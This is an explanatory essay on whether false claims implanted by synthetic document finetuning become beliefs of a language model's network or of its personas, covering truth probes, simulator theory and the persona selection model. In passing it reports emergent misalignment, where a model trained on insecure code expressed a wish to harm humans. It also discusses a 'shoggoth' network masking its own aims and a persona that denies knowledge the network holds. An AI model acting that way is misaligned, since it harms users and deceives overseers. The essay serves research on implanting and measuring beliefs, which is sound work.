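# Whose belief is it when a language model simulates many personas?

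## What does it mean to say that a model has internalised a claim?

Researchers say that a language model has internalised a claim when it repeats the claim, uses it in tasks that never mention it, and keeps to it when challenged. They tend to test this by training models on false claims, because a model that then tells people to bake cakes at 450°F (about 232°C) instead of the usual 350°F (about 177°C) almost certainly learned that from the researchers' training.

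But the same model can write as many different speakers. It can answer as a helpful assistant, write the user's questions, or play Charles Darwin, and what it asserts changes with the speaker. Whether a claim can then count as the model's own belief depends partly on what we mean by belief, and partly on how these models work, how researchers put a claim into them, and what the tests measure.

### From predicting text to answering questions

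A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a neural network, a computation governed by billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next. To write, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the computation again.

The weights get their values mainly from pre-training. Developers feed the network an enormous quantity of text and adjust the weights, little by little, so that the token that really follows receives a higher probability. The quantity they drive down is the loss. For a text with tokens x₁ to x_T it is

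L = −Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

with the sum running over all positions t. A token to which the network had given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token at 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the adjustments go mostly where the network was badly surprised.

That formula has no term for truth. A physics textbook, a court transcript and an ill-informed forum post all count equally as text to predict. But predicting text well requires some sensitivity to who is writing, because an astronomer and an astrologer will finish the same sentence about Mars differently. A network that predicts both well can also write as either. A *persona* is any speaker the network can produce, with its own manner, knowledge and opinions. *Network* here means the weights and the computation they perform, whichever persona is speaking.

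Pre-training alone produces a base model. If asked how hot the oven should be for a sponge cake, a base model may answer, or it may add four more questions, as if continuing a cookery exam. To make the model usable, developers train it further on sample conversations and on ratings of its answers, until it converses by default as one helpful, polite and reasonably well-informed persona, called the *assistant*. This stage is called post-training. Developers often put "Instruct" in the name of a post-trained model, as Meta did with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which has 70 billion weights and appears in several of the experiments below.

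In the chat format, a conversation with an assistant begins with a system turn, which usually contains instructions from whoever runs the service. User turns with the person's messages and assistant turns with the replies follow. Special markers show where each turn begins and ends, and the network receives all of this as a single text. The surrounding software stops the network at the end of an assistant turn and waits for the person to type. Otherwise, the network would go on to write the user's next message, and it could write a system turn too. It uses the same weights for every turn, for a character in a story the assistant tells, and for a newspaper article with no chat around it. Here, *role* means the position from which the text comes, whether that is an assistant turn, a user turn, or a character in a fiction or role-play.

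During post-training, developers commonly leave the user's tokens out of the loss ("mask" them), so the network reads the user's questions but is trained to produce only the assistant's answers. The assistant is therefore the most thoroughly trained of the personas. However, most of the facts it relies on come from pre-training, which happened before the assistant persona existed.

### Putting a false claim into the weights

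The usual method for implanting a claim is synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which further trains an already trained model on texts that another language model has written for the purpose. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) described the procedure and tested it on a range of models. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) revised the procedure and used a larger set of tests. Both papers used the claim that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, which will serve as a running example.

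The researchers begin with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, which they call the universe context. In the one for the cake claim, professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, use frozen butter, and add olive oil, vinegar, boiling water and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract to the batter. The description is long because changing one fact affects related facts, and somebody has to decide how. Slocum and colleagues give the example of gravity falling off with the cube of distance instead of the square. Somebody would then have to decide whether the Earth's year has a different length or some mechanism preserves it. Researchers can settle such questions in advance in the universe context, so that the documents do not contradict one another. Wang and colleagues also write a matching description of the real world (350°F, butter at room temperature),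 and later draw the test questions from the two descriptions.

The researchers derive a handful of key facts from the universe context. For each fact, a language model lists types of document in which it might naturally occur, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The model then sketches specific ideas for each type and writes documents of about 500 tokens each. Finally, it criticises and rewrites every document. Wang and colleagues at first credited this revision with a large gain. In June 2025 they found a bug. The model writing the first drafts had not been given the universe context, and some drafts were inconsistent with it. They report that revision still helps with the bug fixed, but more modestly.

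The training documents are deliberately varied. A network trained on forty thousand paraphrases of one sentence about oven temperature might learn only that sentence. When a textbook states the temperature and a news story assumes it, the network also has to predict what follows from it.

A model trained only on such documents starts bringing up the implanted subject where nobody asked. Slocum and colleagues show a model that was trained on a false history of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioning the drug to someone who wanted advice on a career in healthcare policy. To reduce this, they mix the 40,000 synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages from a public collection called C4, and they open each synthetic document with a fixed tag, which they mask in the loss. Ideally, the model learns to dwell on the subject only after the tag, while the information carries over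 to text without it.

The training then works like pre-training. Every token in each document except the tag counts towards the loss, whoever is supposed to have written the document. Slocum and colleagues use LoRA, which leaves the model's 70 billion original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The synthetic half of the material is about 20 million tokens, and generating it with Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model from Anthropic, costs around $80 per claim. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, a set of notes by later users, mostly follows Slocum and colleagues' recipe but uses the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write most of the documents.

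The standard documents look like web pages and contain no user or assistant, which matters for the question of whose belief results. Yet Slocum and colleagues train a network on them after post-training, when the assistant persona already exists. Synthetic documents can also come earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) put documents about a model's intended conduct between pre-training and the later training in good behaviour.

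The training documents are not always kept separate from the chat format, either. OpenAI's finetuning service accepted only conversations, so for OpenAI's models Wang and colleagues made the user's message the single word "DOCTAG" and put the whole document in the assistant's reply. Slocum and colleagues also experimented with synthetic chats. In one, a user planning a course for apprentice chefs asks for sources on baking temperature, and the assistant says that professionals universally recognise 450°F. They trained on such chats once with the loss on the assistant's words alone and once with the loss on both speakers' words. So "a model trained on the claim" can mean a model trained on anonymous web text that contains the claim, on an assistant's replies that state it, or on both sides of a conversation about it.

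Claims also differ in how much they conflict with what the model has already learned. Slocum and colleagues sort their 24 false claims into four classes by plausibility. Two of the classes depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its pre-training text ends.

| Class | What the claim is up against | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After knowledge cutoff | Nothing in the training text contradicts it | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
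| Before knowledge cutoff | Reports of a recent event, but no basic knowledge of the world | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Subtle | Technical knowledge; the claim sounds right until one looks closely | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | Basic scientific or historical knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

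The classes are rules of thumb for how hard a claim is to implant. The cake claim is in the egregious class, along with eight others, including the claim that Western intelligence agencies invented the Berlin Wall. No law of nature rules out the cake claim, but the web presumably holds a very large number of cake recipes that contradict it.

### Belief as a matter of depth

Wang and colleagues use a loose working definition in which believing a fact means "behaving consistently with that fact in a wide range of contexts", and add that it is uncertain whether language models have beliefs in a meaningful sense. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?*, a more sceptical post on the Alignment Forum, argues that language models have no crisp, easily checked beliefs, only a collection of tendencies that resemble belief, and that the field's main problem is therefore its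 metrics.

Slocum and colleagues respond to this by treating belief as a matter of degree. They define *belief depth* as the extent to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge the model picked up in ordinary pre-training. Because the comparison is with the model's own knowledge, one can apply it without first deciding whether either counts as belief in the human sense. Belief depth has three parts.

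*Generality* means that the model uses the claim in tasks and reasoning that are only indirectly related to it. In one test, the researchers ask the model for a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from plausible guesses, of what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. The question doesn't mention oven temperature, but running ovens hotter changes how long they last, so a model that has absorbed the claim should reason from 450°F and arrive at a different budget. A second language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judges whether the answer fits the false claim or the true fact better, and the researchers discard answers that don't clearly fit either.

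*Robustness* means that the claim survives scrutiny and pressure. In one test, the researchers use the system turn to warn the model that it has just been finetuned on something false and to tell it to "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". They then ask an open question about baking temperatures. In a longer version, Claude 4 Sonnet argues against the claim over four turns and points out the contradictions it leads to.

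*Internal representation* is about how the network computes its answer. If it processes "450°F" in this context the way it processes true statements, that counts towards depth of belief, but if it processes the figure like a known falsehood, the model may be reciting. In the basic test, researchers give the network the true and the false statement about baking and apply a truth probe to each.

### How a truth probe works

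When the network processes a text, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for each token. A truth probe is a small classifier that takes one such list and estimates whether the statement it came from is true. Training the probe does not change the network.

Researchers first need statements whose truth nobody disputes. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a post on probing models after SDF, gives samples from three standard collections: "Ajmer is in India", "41 is smaller than 40", and the translation exercise "The word 'y' means 'and'". They run each statement through the network, record the activations at one layer, and label them true or false. If **a** is the list of activations, the probe computes

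p = σ(**w** · **a** + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The expression **w** · **a** multiplies each activation by its own weight and adds up the products, and b is a constant. The logistic function σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. A total of 2 gives p of about 0.88, a total of 0 gives exactly 0.5, and −2 gives about 0.12. In logistic regression, fitting chooses **w** and b so that p is near 1 for the statements labelled true and near 0 for the others. The difference-of-means, or mass-mean, probe takes less computation because it skips the fitting. It subtracts the average activations of the false statements from those of the true ones and uses the result as **w**. In both methods, **w** is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a statement's activations lie.

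Wang and colleagues built a difference-of-means probe for Claude Haiku 3.5 from 200 pairs of correct and incorrect translations between Spanish and English. The probe averaged 95% accuracy on statements about cities and about which of two numbers is larger, so it had learned something not specific to Spanish. Slocum and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the activations of Llama 3.3 70B at layer 35, using 200 true and false statements from DBpedia14, a database that sorts entities into categories such as company, artist or plant.

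To test the cake claim, the researchers complete a multiple-choice question twice, once with the true answer (350°F) and once with the implanted one (450°F), and run the probe on each version. They count the implanted claim as represented only if the probe classifies 450°F as true and 350°F as false.

The output p looks like a degree of belief, and *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* treats it as one. Strictly, p estimates how likely the statement is to belong with those labelled true in the probe's training set, and a statement can resemble those in ways other than being true.

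True sentences are often also likely ones. "Ajmer is in India" is correct, and a text about Ajmer would probably contain it, so a probe could do well on such sentences by registering how predictable they are. Negated statements help to separate truth from likelihood, because a sentence like "Ajmer is not in Peru" is true but hardly anyone has written it, and the post combines each of its collections with a negated version. Likelihood is a greater worry with SDF, because forty thousand documents about hot ovens make "450°F" a more likely continuation by design. If a probe tracked likelihood, its classification of the cake statements would flip whether or not anything else in the network had changed.

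A probe meant to detect truth may also be detecting coherence with the preceding text. In a story about dragons, "the dragon landed on the roof" fits everything before it but is false of the world. Training a probe only on isolated quiz items doesn't require it to distinguish truth from coherence, so the probe may not do so.

There is also direct evidence that probes use information other than truth. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements, then analysed it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into components that each respond to a recognisable kind of text. Some of the components responded to false statements, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios, to true-or-false labels as such, or to a quality the researchers call "normalness". They attribute this last one to the synthetic documents, which use words of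 surprise more often than ordinary web text does, so an absence of surprise may have helped the probe recognise genuine facts. They note that a probe's ability to separate implanted from genuine claims on such grounds is not evidence that the model disbelieves the implanted ones.

Finetuning can also shift the probe's readings for reasons unrelated to learning a false claim. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* trained a small Llama model on mathematics problems that contained no false claims, and the average gap between the probe's scores for plainly true and plainly false statements shrank from 0.88 to 0.75. The activations may also drift during training, so that a probe fitted beforehand points in a slightly wrong direction. The post refitted its probes to check for this and found the new directions fairly close to the old ones.

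### Who answers the questions

Better probes and harder questions could deal with much of this, but they would leave another gap, because nearly all of these tests are directed at the assistant. A user requests the bakery estimate, and the assistant replies. The warning in the system turn is about what "you" actually believe, and the assistant again answers as that "you". The probe bypasses the reply, but Slocum and colleagues still format its statements as chats in which the user asks a question and the assistant answers, and they take the activations from the answer's last token.

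A pass still tells us something. The cake documents had no assistant in them, so if the assistant now plans a bakery's budget around 450°F, the training has carried over from web-like text into conversation. But at least two different states of the network would produce that pass. The new temperature may have replaced the old one in a stock of baking facts shared by every speaker who would know such things. Or the training may have changed only what the assistant asserts and left 350°F in place for other speakers, such as a user complaining about a dry sponge or a grandmother in a short story reading out her recipe card. The assistant would give the same answers in both cases, so to tell them apart, someone has to have the network write the other speakers and check which temperature they give.

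## Why do some say that only the characters have beliefs?

Suppose someone ran that test and found 450°F everywhere, in the assistant's answers, in the user's complaint and on the grandmother's recipe card. Some researchers would still not say that the network believes it. They hold *simulator theory*, the view that a language model is a system for simulating speakers, and that goals and beliefs belong to those speakers. If they are right, 450°F can be the assistant's belief or the grandmother's, but anyone who asks what the model itself believes has misunderstood what a model is.

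### Physics, an encyclopedia and a guessing game

The name comes from *Simulators*, an essay by a pseudonymous writer called janus. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, AI theorists spent the 2010s arguing over which design for a powerful AI would be safest. One candidate was the "oracle", which would answer questions. In September 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, janus argued that language models like GPT fit none of these designs.

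janus compares the network to the laws of physics. Everything a student does in an exam obeys those laws, but when she gets a question wrong, nobody concludes that physics has failed to master the course. The student at the next desk obeys the same laws and gets it right. In the same way, the network determines how a text goes on, while knowledge and aims belong to the characters in the text, which janus calls simulacra. janus also doubts that there is an actor behind the characters who wants to play them well. An agent that wanted to predict text would presumably try to make the text more predictable, but pre-training never lets the network act on anything, so it has no occasion to learn such a habit.

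*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) starts from the people who wrote the training text, most of whom had beliefs and something they wanted to communicate. Andreas claims that a network predicting the next word sometimes infers a partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text so far. He also claims that this representation then influences what the network writes, much as a person's state of mind influences what they say.

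Andreas demonstrates both claims on a toy encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten propositions that its single author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small network on them without author labels. Of the articles the network then wrote, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. A linear classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's activations at an article's fifth token. No classifier could do much better if the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, because about one O-type article in sixteen opens with five propositions from the same set by chance. Andreas could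 also make the network write as an A-type author, which it did 89% of the time when he set its starting state to the average state for A-type articles.

Andreas thinks this network clearly has no view of its toy world, because it contradicts itself from one article to the next. He says the same of real models whose training text comes from people who disagree. In these models, he writes, beliefs "exist only for individual agents being modeled in context".

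Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) think a language model maintains a range of characters consistent with the conversation so far, rather than committing to one. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* illustrates this with a game of twenty questions, in which a person asks a chatbot to think of an object and tries to guess it. The chatbot makes each answer fit the earlier ones without ever choosing an object, and when the person gives up, it names something that fits them all. If the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which could not happen if it had settled on one at the start. The paper notes that a chatbot could play properly if it wrote its choice down in hidden notes.

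"Role play with large language models" applies the view that only the characters have beliefs to false statements. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup might say that France are the champions. A person who said so would be sincerely mistaken, but the paper argues that the chatbot doesn't literally believe it. On this view, the chatbot is playing a helpful and truthful character, who believes it because a knowledgeable person in 2018 would have. The underlying simulator, according to the paper, has no beliefs of its own, "not even simulated versions".

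The three accounts make different claims. Andreas makes an empirical claim about the inside of the network, and a classifier's failure to find the author's type there would have counted against it. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the network represents its characters, because they mainly want a safe way of talking about language models. Shanahan's later paper *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) recalls the suggestion that the role-play framing permits anthropomorphic language "with a degree of impunity". Andreas grants beliefs to a network that is simulating someone, in the modest sense in which a robot's mapping software has them. For Shanahan and colleagues, a character only appears to have beliefs, to the extent that the performance is convincing, so strictly speaking neither the character nor the network believes anything. Shanahan does not think this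 has to last. His summary of his work on Imperial College London's page *Large Language Models* describes the obstacle as one that developers could overcome, "gradually legitimising the more literal ascription of beliefs".

### The argument in numbers

What these writers share is an argument that one can set out in four steps:

1. Pre-training teaches the network to continue text by any author.
2. The network asserts a claim when it writes as one author and denies it when it writes as another.
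3. Nothing in the training favours one author's opinions as the network's own.
4. So no single set of beliefs belongs to the network.

A formula makes the reasoning more exact. Let c be the text so far, y a possible continuation, and k a persona. Then

P(y | c) = Σₖ P(k | c) · P(y | k, c),

where the sum runs over all personas. P(k | c) is the weight of a persona, meaning how strongly the text so far suggests that this persona is speaking. P(y | k, c) is the probability that this persona would continue with y. Andreas generated his encyclopedia from just such a mixture. For a real network the formula is an idealisation, since nobody can list its personas, but it gets the structure of the argument right.

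Suppose there are only two personas, the assistant and Aristotle, who held that the Earth stands still at the centre of the cosmos. Someone asks whether the Earth orbits the Sun. The assistant says yes with probability 0.99 and Aristotle with probability 0.02. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Prompt | Persona | Weight | Chance of "yes" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant" | Assistant | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.9702 |
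| | Aristotle | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| | **Total** | | | **0.97** |
| "You are Aristotle" | Assistant | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.0495 |
| | Aristotle | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.0190 |
| | **Total** | | | **0.07** |

The weights of the personas changed between the prompts, but neither persona changed its mind. If we want to know how confident the network itself is that the Earth orbits the Sun, 0.97 and 0.07 are equally good answers. Using the weights that the personas have before any prompt doesn't solve this problem, because those weights reflect how much text of each kind the developers collected. Weights of 0.9 for the assistant and 0.1 for Aristotle give 0.89, but if the developers added a few thousand treatises on ancient astronomy, that figure would drop, even though nobody had learned anything new about the Sun.

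The formula can also be used to quantify the problem with testing only the assistant. Suppose that before the training every persona gives 450°F for a cake with probability 0.01, and that training might raise this to 0.9 either for the assistant alone or for every persona. In a chat where the assistant has a weight of 0.98, the probability of the answer 450°F is then 0.88 if only the assistant changed and 0.90 if every persona did, a barely noticeable difference. In a story where the grandmother has a weight of 0.97 and the assistant 0.03, the probabilities are 0.04 and 0.90.

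### Do the premises hold?

Pre-training clearly covers every kind of author, and the network learns to tell them apart. In *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, a page of forum posts, janus describes testing whether the base version of GPT-4 could predict who wrote two comments from a discussion. The model gave the correct name a probability of about 92% for a comment by the essayist Gwern and about 6% for one by the researcher Beth Barnes. Another user pointed out that Gwern was an easy case, with more than 11,000 comments on the same forum.

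But much of what a network learns in pre-training has little to do with authors. For example, any writer who can multiply will work out 347 × 28 as 9,716. A network that had to learn multiplication separately for each writer would learn it very slowly.

There is also good evidence that the network asserts and denies the same thing. Andreas discusses TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers online are wrong because of urban legends and popular misunderstandings. A model answered about 38% of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had thought carefully about them, and below 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

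However, such experiments use questions on which authors disagree. Aristotle and the assistant would both say that olive trees grow in Greece. If each says so with probability 0.99, the formula gives 0.99 whatever their weights, because the weights add up to one. The argument therefore doesn't apply where the personas agree. A habitual liar would deny that olive trees grow in Greece, but to write a consistent liar, the network needs some way of telling which answer the liar should avoid. So the argument shows at most that the network has no settled opinion of its own on questions that divide its personas.

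The claim that nothing favours one author is roughly true of pre-training, where the loss rewards predicting a common mistake as much as predicting a fact. On TruthfulQA with the ordinary prompt, larger models gave more wrong answers than smaller ones. Post-training, however, does favour the assistant. Simulator theorists therefore face two replies, one about knowledge the personas share and one about the assistant's special position.

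### Knowledge that no character owns

To play Charles Darwin well, the network has to leave out the double helix, which nobody had described when he died in 1882. Darwin could not have known to leave it out. Something in the network links the double helix to the twentieth century and Darwin to the nineteenth, and this is used to keep the double helix out of Darwin's lines. That knowledge belongs to no one in the conversation, and the network would use the same dates to write lines for a historian or a quiz master.

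Andreas gives an example that shows this shared knowledge. He had a version of GPT-3 continue a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When Pat is a physicist in the story, Pat predicts that they will fall at the same rate. When Pat has never seen the demonstration before, Pat predicts that the ball will land first, and the network adds a correction, explaining that the chamber contains no air to slow the leaf. The network therefore used the same physics both to give Pat a correct belief and to correct Pat's mistake. The professor prompt for TruthfulQA is also evidence of shared knowledge. It contained no information about the test questions, so the additional right answers must have come from the weights.

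A simulator theorist can answer that whoever corrects Pat is one more persona, the narrator, who knows some physics. That works for the story, but a chat with Darwin has no visible narrator, so the theorist has to suppose an unseen author who knows about the double helix and doesn't mention it. The theorist would have to do the same for every other character, and the unseen author would always have to know whatever the network draws on. An author who writes every character and has all the network's information is hard to tell apart from the network.

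Another answer is that containing information is not the same as believing it. A library contains the date of Darwin's death, and no one thinks the library believes it. Unlike a library, though, the network uses the date whenever it determines what Darwin could have heard of, and this at least resembles what people do with their beliefs.

The comparison with physics is weakest in explaining where a character's knowledge comes from, as janus partly concedes. What a student knows is in her head, and the laws of physics are the same whether or not she has studied. But the prompt "You are Charles Darwin" is only four words long, and nearly everything else about the simulated Darwin comes from the network. Shanahan and colleagues also allow for this when they describe a chatbot as saying something false "in good faith" if it is playing a truthful character and has "incorrect information encoded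 in its weights". They suggest identifying such cases by generating the answer many times, because a model with wrong information will keep giving the same answer, while one that is making things up will give a different answer each time. A network trained on forty thousand documents about hot ovens would presumably keep giving 450°F. Their account therefore implies that the network contains something, prior to any character, that researchers can change by training on a false claim.

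Given this reply, defenders of simulator theory can no longer claim that everything resembling belief belongs to the characters, but they can still deny that the shared information is a belief. Whether they are right depends on what one requires of a belief.

### What changes when developers favour one persona

Most people interact only with the assistant persona, which is also the most thoroughly trained. One might therefore treat its opinions as the model's own, just as we judge a novelist's opinions by her interviews rather than by what her villains say.

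Post-training raises one persona's weight in the formula in almost every context, but a simulator theorist will say that a persona with a weight of 0.98 is still a persona. The model can still simulate Aristotle when a user asks. Users have also gotten chatbots to produce threats and abuse that their developers had tried to train away. Shanahan and colleagues warn against concluding that this reveals the network's real character. In their view, there is no "true authentic voice" underneath, so the polite voice isn't authentic either.

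However, their paper deals with base models. They call the effect of further training on their account "unclear" and add that the distinction between simulator and characters may start to break down. If post-training only changes how likely the model is to play each character, the distinction stands. But post-training might also change what other personas say, or give the network tendencies that show up whoever is speaking. The assistant's opinions would then not belong to that character alone. To tell which of these is true, we would need to know what post-training does.

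### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), all of Anthropic, argue that a network learns during pre-training to simulate many personas, based on real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of these personas, the assistant. They credit the basic idea to janus, Andreas, Shanahan and others. In their view, to predict what a chatbot will do, one should ask what the assistant is like. They consider it risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the network but sensible to attribute them to the assistant, as readers do with a character in a novel.

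The account treats every training example as evidence about the assistant's character. When developers reward an answer, training makes the assistant more like the sort of person who would give that answer. This explains a result called emergent misalignment. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests, and it began to express a wish to harm humans, although the training examples had never mentioned one.

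Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the network initially assigns a probability of 0.98 to the assistant being competent and decent and 0.02 to its being malicious. A decent assistant slips a security hole into the code with probability 0.001, a malicious one with probability 0.2. Multiplying gives 0.00098 and 0.004, so after a single example of insecure code, the probability that the assistant is malicious rises to about 80%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both kinds of assistant would supply it about equally often, so the example would leave the probabilities about the same. This is consistent with experiments in which researchers kept the same insecure code but added a request for it to the prompts, and the broad misbehaviour didn't appear.

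Marks and colleagues mention a related experiment that matters more for implanted claims. Training a model to use old-fashioned names for birds led it to say that the United States has 38 states, which was correct in the 1880s. The proposed explanation is that the assistant had taken on the persona of someone from the nineteenth century. This is more plausible than the idea that training on bird names erased what the network had learned about the other states. So a model's answer to a factual question can change because the speaker has changed, while the facts stored in the network stay much the same. Asking only for the number of states would not show whether the speaker or the stored facts had changed.

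Documents can also change an assistant's persona by describing it in ordinary prose. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so, but it answered in German when told to answer as Pangolin.

Marks and colleagues also point to behaviour that developers are unlikely to have trained on purpose. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Such remarks make sense if the network builds its assistant out of human characters.

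The activations provide more direct evidence. In GPT-4o, researchers found a component that largely controls emergent misalignment and also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Another group found a direction in the activations that separates the assistant from less assistant-like characters. This direction already exists in the base model, where it seems to represent helpful human professionals. Post-training does add some components, but in one comparison fewer than 1% of the components were specific to the post-trained model. Marks and colleagues note that this evidence may be biased, because components left over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, and researchers would then mostly find the old ones.

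Some model behaviour doesn't look like that of any human character. Models have written that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, answered no and then, a line later, yes. Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to the limits of the network, which tries to portray a competent assistant and fails. They compare this to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have intended the mistake or may not know the correct temperature.

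The comparison is reasonable, but if human-like behaviour supports the theory and inhuman behaviour is treated as clumsy execution, few observations can count against the theory. The comparison also brings back the idea that the network itself can know things. To explain why assistants miscount the letter R in "strawberry", Marks and colleagues say that the network itself probably doesn't know the number. If ignorance can belong to the network rather than to its characters, knowledge presumably can too.

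### Is there anything behind the assistant?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the assistant character fully explains the model's behavior, and describe a range of views. They focus mainly on aims, but the same question applies to beliefs.

One extreme view is that the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the assistant as a mask. It plays the assistant because that serves its own aims, and it could in principle stop. It might also believe that cakes bake at 350°F while the assistant says 450°F. The opposite view is that the network is like an operating system, and the assistant is like a person in a simulated world that it runs. The network has no aims, and there would be no point in looking for beliefs outside the personas. A third view, between these two, is that post-training might create a router, a simple mechanism for choosing which persona speaks. The router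 could, for instance, search for a persona that keeps the user talking, even if none of the personas cares about that.

There might also be another persona between the network and the assistant, such as an actor who plays the assistant, perhaps unfaithfully, or an author with a plot in mind. For example, an author who plans for an AI character to go bad later in a novel could still write it as sincere in the first chapter.

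Some observations fit the operating-system end of the range. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without any chat formatting, the network continued it as if it were part of a data file instead of writing a poem, much as a base model might. Outside the chat format, they usually see no more sign of consistent aims in post-trained networks than in base models.

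A test with coin flips fits this view less well. The network has to continue a message in the user's turn that stops just before the result of a coin flip, which will decide between two tasks. Heads means a harmless probability puzzle, one of the tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 most prefers, and tails means writing a program to help poison a city's water supply. The network wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Marks and colleagues repeated this with 50 combinations, pairing five tasks the model likes with five it dislikes and swapping the sides of the coin. The post-trained network consistently favoured the outcome the assistant would prefer, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

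The assistant was not speaking in these tests, and a user has no control over how a coin lands, so post-training had changed more than the assistant's own lines. Those who hold the shoggoth view can say that the network has acquired preferences that match the assistant's. Those who see the network as an author can say that it has learned to write stories in which things go the assistant's way. Defenders of the operating system view speak of "persona leakage", meaning that the assistant's traits have spread to the other personas. Marks and colleagues do not think their observations strongly favour any of these views. The tests also concern preferences, which could spread to other speakers without the assistant's opinions about ovens spreading too. But the results do count against the strict version of simulator theory, in which a post-trained network is still purely a predictor and training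 only changes which character it predicts.

They acknowledge that their account is tentative, that agency has no agreed definition, and that their discussion relies heavily on analogies. They are unsure how complete the persona selection model is, and expect that much more post-training could give networks aims that belong to no persona. But they had not noticed the model's predictions getting worse during 2025, when post-training grew considerably.

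One of their examples shows how a persona can sincerely deny knowing something that the network contains. A network has two personas, Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the network to be well informed but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Games. Bob would be telling the truth when he said he didn't know who won, even though the results would still be in the weights and available to Alice.

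## Which thing could hold the belief, and what would show it?

In the example of Alice and Bob, whether "the model" knows who won at the 2024 Olympics depends on whether we mean the network, Alice or Bob. Philosophers and AI researchers have attributed beliefs to the network, the assistant persona, a character in one conversation and the conversation itself, and some say that none of these believes anything. These proposals differ in what would count as believing an implanted claim and in what should happen to that claim when the model starts speaking as someone else.

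### Belief as a useful pattern

Several of the proposals build on the intentional stance, one of three ways the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we use what its makers meant it to do. From the intentional stance, we attribute beliefs and desires to it and expect it to do what makes sense given them. We could in principle predict what an assistant will tell someone baking a sponge cake by following billions of multiplications, but it is much quicker to suppose that the assistant wants to help and believes that cakes bake at 350°F.

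People take this stance towards almost anything. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) mentions a watch that "doesn't realise" the clocks have changed and a phone that "thinks" it is in the car park, and treats such remarks as useful turns of phrase. Dennett's own view was stronger. As Keeling and Street explain it in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026), a thing has beliefs if attributing them lets us predict its behaviour efficiently, accurately and robustly. The beliefs are then "real patterns", meaning that some description of the data is more efficient than a complete record of every element.

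Their example comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A glider is a group of five cells that are on, and it reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. A complete record of a 200 by 200 grid over 400 steps has 16 million entries. If the grid contains only a glider, the glider's starting position and rule of movement give the same information in a line or two.

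Many philosophers reject interpretationism, the view that such a pattern is all there is to belief. Even if it is right, it doesn't identify the believer, because we can take the intentional stance towards a network, a persona or a conversation. We would have to find out which attribution predicts the most relative to its length.

### The network

Critics who compare the network to a library mean that it only passes on what the writers of its training text believed. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) points to a problem for this comparison. A model can coin a name for something that none of those writers had heard of, and then use the name to refer to that thing. The paper argues that beliefs, desires and intentions explain this more easily than implementation details do. It concludes only that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become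 more confident that language models have beliefs. But those beliefs could equally belong to the persona that coins the name, so the argument is stronger as a case against the library comparison than as a case that the network is the believer.

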